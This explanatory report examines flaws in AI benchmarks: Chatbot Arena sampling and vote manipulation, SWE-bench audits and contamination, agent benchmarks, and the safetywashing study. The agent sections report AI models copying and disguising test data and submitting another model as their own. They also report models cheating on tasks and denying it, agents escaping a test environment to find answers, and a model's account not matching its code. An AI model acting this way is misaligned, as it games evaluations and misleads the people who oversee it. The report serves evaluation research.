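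Part of the imbalance comes from how often the Arena shows each model. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Chiang and colleagues had proposed a rule that favours pairs of models for which another vote would add the most precision. Under that rule, a pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to appear as an equally unpredictable pair with 10,000 votes. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the Arena was using it. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. This is sensible for a free website, but it gives the most data to companies that already lead.

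Private testing adds to the imbalance. When Cohere went from testing one variant to testing three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies that serve their own models receive every question sent to those models, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to use public data or request 20% of their battles from the Arena.

### Training on Arena conversations

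Chatbot Arena's questions are more useful to a developer because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 short conversations that had reached Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Counting close paraphrases raised this to 9%.

To measure how much such data helps, they fine-tuned one of Cohere's base models three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena. The language model GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

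| Arena conversations in the training material | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, the exam benchmark, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the Arena and expect that companies with more data could gain more.

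LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment is not evidence of a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its model rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation came from ordinary models, and it may be weaker for a model trained on this kind of question.

The experiment also did not compare Arena data with conversations from another source. The model without Arena data may have done badly because it had seen too few ordinary chats, in which case any good collection of them would have helped. The experiment still supports a smaller claim, that a developer with many Arena conversations can make its model better at similar questions without making it better at exams. This is much like Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' finding about training for the test task. How many Arena points the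 improvement would add remains unknown.

### Models that leave the Arena

The Arena cannot keep every old model running. Its software listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing. These included 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. LMArena did not challenge the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring models can distort the scores because the questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, but the Bradley-Terry model assumes that a win means the same thing whenever it occurs. Singh and colleagues compare this assumption to using chess results to predict who would win at tennis.

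They simulated four models and two kinds of task. Most battles in the first half used one kind, and most in the second half used the other. Removing one model halfway through changed the final order of the three that stayed. A further simulation showed that scores become unreliable if the models split into groups that rarely or never meet. The simulations show that the problem is possible, but the researchers do not show that it has changed the Arena's actual ranking or that the real network of battles has split up. The Arena was checking for this kind of error when it brought back the old GPT-4 in 2023.

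### How few votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (August 2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote influences the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

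Removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a dataset of 50,000, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test, were notably more robust, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert judges and carefully written questions. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on language models' judgements.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues deliberately removed the votes that mattered most to the ranking, much as Oh removed the tasks that helped the winner most. If two chatbots have met 1,000 times and one leads by 501 votes to 499, taking away three of its wins reverses the order, but that lead was too small to be meaningful anyway. The finding is a good reason to ignore which of several nearly equal models ranks first, but it is not evidence that the top model belongs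 in 30th place.

Deliberate manipulation could do more damage. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several forms of it on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Each form could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise one by up to 45. Nearly every model tested could gain places. The largest gains are worst cases, and the experiments allowed up to 10,000 manipulated votes, about a tenth of the dataset. The live site has far more votes, checks for bots and limits voting from one address. Fleisig and colleagues propose defences and stress that even an impartially run leaderboard is vulnerable if it relies on Bradley-Terry scores and lets anyone ask questions, vote or submit models.

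### A business paid by the laboratories

The Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to the developers it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualised revenue, which projects recent income over a full year, had reached $100 million by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay according to use, so income could also fall quickly. By June, visitors had submitted over 10 million comparisons.

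Arena's backers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the company is valued at $1.7 billion, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. Arena has expanded into rankings of coding, AI agents and, more recently, safety.

The founders defend the arrangement by citing what they call structural neutrality. Members of the public vote without knowing which company made each answer, and a formula turns the votes into scores, so an employee cannot simply give a customer a better rank. The company also has a commercial reason to be fair, since laboratories would have little use for its analyses if people stopped trusting the ranking. The service needs funding because it is free to use and runs expensive models for millions of conversations.

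Arena's paid service creates a possible conflict of interest because the company, not its voters, decides how often each model appears, when to retire it, how many variants a developer may test and which scores become public. These decisions were the subjects of the 2025 dispute, and a generous rule on any of them might benefit a large customer. Because customers pay by use, the company may also earn more when laboratories test more. None of this is evidence that a payment has ever changed a score. Outsiders could check for favouritism much more easily if Arena regularly published its sampling rates, its retirements and the results of all private tests, as Singh and colleagues had asked before the company had a paid service.

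## Coding and agent benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, developers wanted to know whether language models could complete tasks, such as repairing a program, in addition to answering questions. A model that completes such tasks is called an agent. It works in a loop with ordinary software called a harness or scaffold. The model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates its next step.

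Agent benchmarks score a model and its harness together, whereas an exam benchmark such as MMLU needs only a model and a prompt. The harness can greatly affect the score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of coding tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and gets three attempts, at least one of which must succeed. Its expected score is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, it still scores 50% with three attempts. Readers therefore cannot convert a three-attempt score into a one-attempt score without the results for each task. Limits on time and computing power also affect scores, and they favor some agents over others.

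### Two scores for the same model

In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released new models with tables of benchmark scores. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables and found large differences in the scores reported for models that were already public.

| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's figure | Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
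| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |

Meta's figures are higher than Anthropic's on one benchmark and lower on the other, so no simple correction would reconcile them. Marie suspects that the two companies used different benchmark versions, harnesses, tools, budgets or scoring. Opus 5 beats Sol on AutomationBench in both companies' tables, which fits Hardt's view that rankings are more stable than scores. But a table that took Sol's score from Meta and Opus 5's from Anthropic would put Sol ahead by about 20 points.

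Companies mix benchmark scores from different sources. Google copied its OSWorld figure for Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement, and both Google and Meta took rivals' scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, from a public leaderboard. Marie accepts this if the test conditions are the same. But a company may try many settings for its new model and then compare it with an older result for a rival, perhaps from a cheaper setting. Musgrave and colleagues found the same unequal effort in metric learning papers.

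### SWE-bench Verified

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, first appeared in 2023. Its tasks come from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a reported problem for which a programmer wrote a fix and tests. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before that fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. To succeed, the new code must pass the tests that the old code failed, and still pass others that the old code passed.

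The programmers wrote these tests to check their own fixes, so some tests reject other correct solutions. For example, one bug report was about a program ignoring a setting. The test required a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not read.

OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and worried that unfair tasks made the models look less capable than they were. Working with SWE-bench's creators, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They removed every task that drew a serious objection from at least one reviewer, which was 68.3% of the tasks. In August 2024 OpenAI released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar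 difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how SWE-bench Verified scores became a regular part of product launches and sales presentations. OpenAI stopped reporting the score on 23 February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and gives two reasons to distrust the benchmark.

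The first was faulty tasks. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not include. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

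The 59.4% is a share of the audited tasks, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, three points above the record.

The second reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify, yet the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and test them for memorization. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for at least some tasks.

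OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added. The 31 suspicious tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record improved over the previous six months, though GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by lucky guesses. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI might also gain from retiring a test that makes its rivals look good, though the evidence implicated OpenAI's own model too.

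### What audits found in the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had built from longer and more realistic tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark's public part as 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark as well. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and a group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark on 8 July, the same week it released GPT-5.6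 Sol.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%. At least 7.7 points of the record 80.3% must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 14.4 points by the engineers' count. Some of the broken tasks, which the engineers put at 9.4% of the benchmark, had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Models may also have guessed or remembered hidden requirements. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 in April had included a footnote about evidence of memorisation on SWE-Bench Pro.

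Both benchmarks took their tasks from public projects, whose tests were not written to grade other people's solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for evaluation. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) thinks the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for building tests that are worth the effort.

### When agents do the climbing

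Researchers used to do hill-climbing themselves, but agents can now do much of it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well they do it. An agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one powerful processor, and must train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark. It may use any method and data, but may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. There are four base models and seven benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice and other skills.

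| What was tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% |
| Base models, untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Base models after training by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| The developers' own finished versions | 51.1% |

A later version of *PostTrainBench* reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. Much of the early gain is less impressive than it looks, because untrained models often produce the right answer in the wrong format. Worked examples alone raise their average by 10.6 points, about two thirds of the gain Opus 4.6 achieved by training them.

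On a single narrow target, however, agents can beat professional teams. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on BFCL, a test of using software functions correctly, while Google's own finished version scored 67%. The agent only had to raise this one score, whereas Google needed a model that was good at many things. Specialising in one benchmark is a familiar weakness of leaderboard research, but an agent can now produce such a model in a working day. Most agents wrote several versions of their training program for each task, and some wrote at least ten.

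The agents also broke the rules. Another language model inspected the runs and flagged 23 cases of contamination in a group of newly tested agents. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, in 84 runs. It copied test questions into training data and in one case renamed the functions in them, which made the copying harder to spot. It also engaged in adaptive overfitting within a single ten-hour run, studying which BFCL questions its model had failed and writing training examples aimed at those failures.

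Some violations may have been mistakes. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the BFCL test questions, which are stored online under the label "train". Others are harder to excuse. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model as its own work and wrote the reason in its code. Rank and colleagues gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, but they acknowledge that the model inspecting the runs could miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules.

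They conclude that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results weakly support this as a general rule, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags.

PostTrainBench has itself become a target. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several recent systems that raised scores on it, mostly by giving the agent a better workflow. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of similar tasks and trains the agents themselves on them. This may teach a useful skill, but it is also training for the test task, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed can distort comparisons.

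### How often models cheat

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. Unlike memorising answers, it can happen on a benchmark the model has never seen. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

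Gray Swan, an AI security company, published the newest rates in December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives more of the results. The table lists Gray Swan's rates alongside approximate rates that *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported in November, from a benchmark that Goodhart Labs is still developing.

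| Model | Gray Swan | Goodhart Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 30% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | – |

Opus 5.5 cheated about seven times as often on one test as on the other, and was distinguishable from Fable 5.2 on only one of them. Cheating rates depend on how tempting the shortcuts are and what the graders count, so they don't measure how often a model cheats in everyday work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 older models, but it used different tasks from either test, so the figures can't be used to infer a trend.

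Graders can also misjudge a case. peralice at first took some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors because the model's explanations sounded honest, but the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described. The model also cheated less in one environment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so a low cheating rate in a test may not hold elsewhere.

### Remedies and what they cost

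One form of cheating, looking up the answer during the test, is easy to prevent. Epoch AI, a research group, runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). These measures can't remove an answer the model memorised in training.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start. They compiled eight recurring flaws from past incidents and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for these flaws. OpenAI's second audit also relied partly on agents, so better models are making such checks both easier and more necessary.

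Running all models with the same set-up, as the Center for AI Safety does on SWE-Bench Pro, removes the confusion that Marie found, but the choice of set-up can change which model scores higher. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.1% in Anthropic's. In an open-source harness that works with both, the OpenAI model fell to 7.7% while the Anthropic model scored 17.3%. The open-source results come from single runs, but a drop of 12 points is far larger than the usual variation between averages. A common harness is fairer because it tests models under identical conditions, but it is less like what customers use than each company's own harness.

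Keeping test tasks secret protects against contamination. Writing new tasks privately, instead of collecting them from public sources, gives partial protection. Experts wrote the tasks for OpenAI's GDPval this way, and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI admits that this takes a lot of resources. If the tasks also stay secret, readers have to trust the reported score.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for both public and private tests. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, how they checked for leaks, and how uncertain the result is. They would also report a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI released its reviewers' judgements on individual tasks in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it did not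 do so after either audit in 2026.

An audit trail would let a buyer see, for instance, that a model had gained five points mainly on broken tasks. Producing one would take a lot of work, since SWE-bench Verified still had serious faults after 93 developers had reviewed its source tasks. Publishing every hidden requirement would also help model developers train for the test, so organisers might have to withhold some details until they retire the tasks.

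### Internal tests

A laboratory can defend its public scores by citing its own strict tests. If a new version improves on a public benchmark but not on unpublished tasks, the developers can recognise overfitting and correct it before release. Developers have good reason to check for this. OpenAI, for example, bases safety and release decisions partly on its evaluations.

A laboratory's internal benchmark works much like Kaggle's private scores, but Kaggle does not compete in its own contests. The laboratory also trains the model and decides which results to publish. If it chooses between versions of a model by their internal scores, it can gradually overfit that test too. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI did not say what the tasks were or how it had checked them, and gave no results for other companies'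 models.

Outsiders can run a released model on public tasks in their own harness, check those tasks for unfair tests, and prompt the model to see whether it has memorised fixes. They can also check companies' results tables against each other for contradictions. They usually cannot find out what a model was trained on, how many settings a company tried before publishing a score, or whether an internal test is any good.

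## Safety as a benchmark problem and the safetywashing study, 2018 to 2024

Benchmarks drew thousands of researchers into image recognition and language modelling, and some people who worried about the dangers of AI concluded that safety needed benchmarks too. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* argues that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants to popularise a new research area has to define a metric for it and build a benchmark around that metric. The Center is a nonprofit research group led by Dan Hendrycks, who had earlier helped create the exam benchmark MMLU.

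Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter, commenting on a list of open safety problems he had compiled with colleagues, that the work needed thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine learning community should take part. The few people already persuaded by arguments about AI risk could not supply that many, but a newcomer can try to raise a benchmark score without accepting those arguments. Supporters of the benchmark strategy add that datasets tend to outlast methods. Most language-processing techniques from before BERT are obsolete, but a good test can stay useful when a new kind of model replaces the old one.

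Critics reply that a field has to understand a problem before it can measure it. In their view, new safety researchers are right to be unsure what to work on, and an early metric would make them more confident without making them more likely to be right. How strong this objection is depends on the danger. It is fairly easy to test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime, but much harder to write a test for a danger that no existing system poses.

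The Center for AI Safety supported its argument with SafeBench, a prize competition for benchmarks that opened in March 2024. Its newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, who shared $250,000. Judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easily people could evaluate the results. Three of the winners, Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench, measure how well AI systems attack computers or correct errors in biological laboratory procedures. These tests can warn of danger, but competing for the highest score on them would produce more dangerous systems, so they serve a different purpose from benchmarks meant to get people to improve a score.

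### Image classifiers as an early trial

Researchers had already tried a safety leaderboard on a narrower problem, adversarial robustness, which is a model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone has altered the input to cause a mistake. An image classifier without it may recognise a photograph of a cat, then call it something else after changes too slight for a person to notice.

Many papers proposed defences and reported that they worked. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that the ICLR conference had accepted that year, and defeated six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 more from leading conferences and bypassed all of them. The cause resembled the unequal tuning behind false progress in metric learning and recommender systems. Researchers had worked harder on building their defences than on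 breaking them, and they chose the tests themselves.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by how often they still classify images correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, has altered them. The paper says the main weakness of this approach is that a defence may survive the standard attacks but still fail against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed specifically for that defence.

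According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is now the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. But it lists only robust models, so readers cannot see how much ordinary accuracy was lost in making them robust. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary models for comparison and finds that the newest robust models are closer to them in ordinary accuracy than early ones were, though the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

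This trial partly supports the case for safety benchmarks. A common test replaced claims that nobody could compare, and researchers made measurable progress on robustness to small changes in an image, which gains in ordinary accuracy had not produced. But this kind of robustness is much easier to define than honesty or good intentions, so the success may not carry over to them.

### How the safetywashing study worked

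If a safety benchmark measured mostly general ability, the researchers it attracted would be speeding up AI development in general, and a company could train a larger model and announce its higher score as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named this practice in *Safetywashing*, a study led by the Center for AI Safety, and tested how many safety benchmarks would allow it.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. This gave a table with 26 rows and 12 columns.
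2. They rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
3. They calculated the first principal component, which is the set of 12 weights that spreads the models' weighted totals as widely as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.)
4. They took each model's weighted total as its capability score.
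5. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark and, where necessary, reversed its scores so that higher meant safer.
6. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores, and called it the capabilities correlation.

The component captured 70.8% of the variance in the table. To see what this means, suppose that every pair of b benchmarks had the same correlation r. The first component would then weight all of them equally, and its share of the variance would be

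(1 + (b − 1) · r) / b.

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of 67.5% between capability benchmarks. If every pair of the 12 benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component, which they use as the capability score, would explain 70.2% of the variance. This is very close to the actual figure, so the capability score is probably close to a plain average of the 12 rescaled scores. Capability scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

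The rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the order of the models. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of the differences are 1 and one is 0, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Two swaps between neighbours are the only disagreement.

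For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. They call correlations below 40% low. As a check, they calculated each safety benchmark's correlation with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

### What the correlations were

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
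|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 89% | 92% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judging model rates highly | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA | Answers science questions at PhD level | 78% | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins visitors' votes | 62% | 62% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −31% | −15% |
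| BBQ, ambiguous part | Avoids stereotypes when a text leaves the answer open | −37% | −18% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids doing harm in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. The ethics results suggest one possible dividing line, between tests of knowledge and tests of behavior. ETHICS tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, and more capable models scored higher. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure behavior, and more capable models did worse on them. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because intuitive arguments had been a poor guide elsewhere.

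Adversarial tests also varied in how closely their scores correlated with capabilities. ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool the models of 2019, had a correlation of 82%. AdvGLUE, which makes GLUE questions harder with typos and paraphrases, had a correlation of 66%. The original questions had 62%, so the alterations had not made the test measure something else.

Some of the high figures are weaker evidence against safety research than they look. GPQA is in the table because researchers use it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. An experiment might test whether people judge a model's answers better with a certain kind of help. A model's own GPQA score does not measure that, and Hugging Face used GPQA as an ordinary capability test on its second leaderboard. The 78% figure shows that a developer shouldn't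 present a GPQA score as evidence of safety, but it reveals little about whether oversight research works. Ren and colleagues, however, think much of this research is in practice an effort to answer more questions correctly.

The safetywashing study's clearest example of actual misuse is BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. BBQ's makers also included questions that the text does answer, as a check on reading comprehension. This second set had a capabilities correlation of 77%, yet Google DeepMind reported it among its safety results. Ren and colleagues suggest that companies do this for public relations, that researchers describe capability work as safety to win grants, and that people assume any paper from a safety team must be about safety. The correlations show that all of this is possible,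 but the study did not measure how often it happens.

### How the metric can create the correlation

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers measure calibration in at least two ways. Let c be the model's confidence in an answer and p the share of answers given with that confidence that are right. The Brier score is then

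average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p).

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on how often the model is right, and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The other measure, root mean square (RMS) calibration error, is the square root of the first term alone. Lower is better on both measures. Two invented models show the difference.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | RMS error | Brier score |
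|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but B has a much better Brier score because it is right more often. Among the 26 chat models, the correlation between calibration and accuracy on MMLU was 96% when calibration was measured by Brier score and 20% when it was measured by RMS error, using the same questions and answers. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score suitable for comparing two ways of calibrating one model, but misleading for comparing different models.

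The low correlation for RMS error is less robust than the high correlation for the Brier score. It was 39% on MedQA, a set of medical questions, and 48% on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects. The PIQA figure is above the study's threshold for a low correlation.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capabilities also depended on the metric. The 81% in the table is for the multiple-choice version. When models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only whether the answers were true, the correlation was 33%. It was 73% when answers also had to be informative. A model can be fully truthful by declining to answer, but more capable models were better at being both truthful and informative. Neither way of scoring written answers is wrong, but a developer who wants to show progress can choose between them.

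### Whether a correlated test can still be useful

A property that improves with capability can still matter for safety. A chatbot that spreads fewer misconceptions is safer in that respect, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues accept this. Their main advice is that if larger models will become more truthful anyway, safety researchers should spend their effort on problems that will remain or get worse, such as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge.

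This advice assumes that the improvement will be large enough and come soon enough. A rank correlation can't establish either, because it compares how models rank, not how well they score. The most capable model could rank first on truthfulness and still repeat one misconception in five.

A benchmark with a high capabilities correlation can also show a real gain in safety if the experiment holds capability fixed. If a new training method raises a model's TruthfulQA score by ten points and leaves its MMLU score unchanged, greater general ability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues reply that rules requiring such controls have seldom lasted. Early work on classifiers' resistance to blurred or noisy images used metrics that corrected for ordinary accuracy, but later papers went back to metrics that didn't. Ren and colleagues would rather build the correction into the benchmark, as RMS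 error does. That protects better against careless use, but researchers' failure to keep using controls doesn't make a properly controlled experiment less informative.

The correlation also doesn't show why the two scores rise together. Among schoolchildren of all ages, shoe size correlates with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, so the correlation doesn't mean that a reading test measures foot size. Similarly, developers may have put more safety training into their larger and more expensive models. A high capabilities correlation is a good reason to suspect that a safety test measures capability, and examining the test's questions can help determine whether it does.

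The reverse inference is weaker still. Ren and colleagues grant that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, and a test that gave out random scores would have a correlation near zero. Noise pulls any correlation towards zero, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √R,

where R is the share of the differences in safety scores that is not noise. If a test has a true correlation of 80% with capability but only a quarter of the differences in its scores are real, the observed figure is 40%, on the edge of what the study calls low. Benchmark designers who want a low capabilities correlation could therefore get one by writing a small or sloppy test, which is what Goodhart's law would lead one to expect if the correlation became a target.

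A strong negative correlation with capability can also make a safety score misleading. The biosecurity part of WMDP correlates with capability as strongly as any test in the table, but negatively. A developer cannot improve this score by building a more capable model, so Ren and colleagues consider the test safe from safetywashing. But a developer with a weak model could present the model's lack of dangerous knowledge as a safety feature. The score is most informative about methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving its other abilities intact.

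Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from imagined high-level risks down to research problems, a counterproductive guide for research. Their evidence for this is thin because they do not count how often any particular theorist predicted correctly. They list intuitive arguments on both sides of each question and show which side the correlations support. They skip the arguments for WMDP because the answer is obvious in advance, so intuition worked in that case.

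### Twenty-six models

Twenty-six models is a small sample for estimating a correlation. If the models were independent, a standard approximation would give 95% intervals of about 64% to 92% for ETHICS, −20% to 55% for RMS calibration error on MMLU, and −63% to 8% for human jailbreaks. The high correlations are therefore clearly high, but many of the low estimates could reflect moderate correlations.

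The models were not independent either. They came from eight developers, and eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen 1.5. All had downloadable weights, so the main analysis left out the leading commercial models of 2024. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. Capability might be a much weaker predictor of safety for someone choosing among models of similar ability.

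The study repeated most of its tests on 27 base models. The large positive correlations mostly held, and the correlation for sycophancy was almost unchanged at −66%, but some others changed a lot. The correlation for human jailbreaks went from −31% to −79%, probably because base models have not learned to refuse, so more capable ones give more useful answers to harmful requests. The correlation for the ambiguous part of BBQ changed sign, from −37% to 31%.

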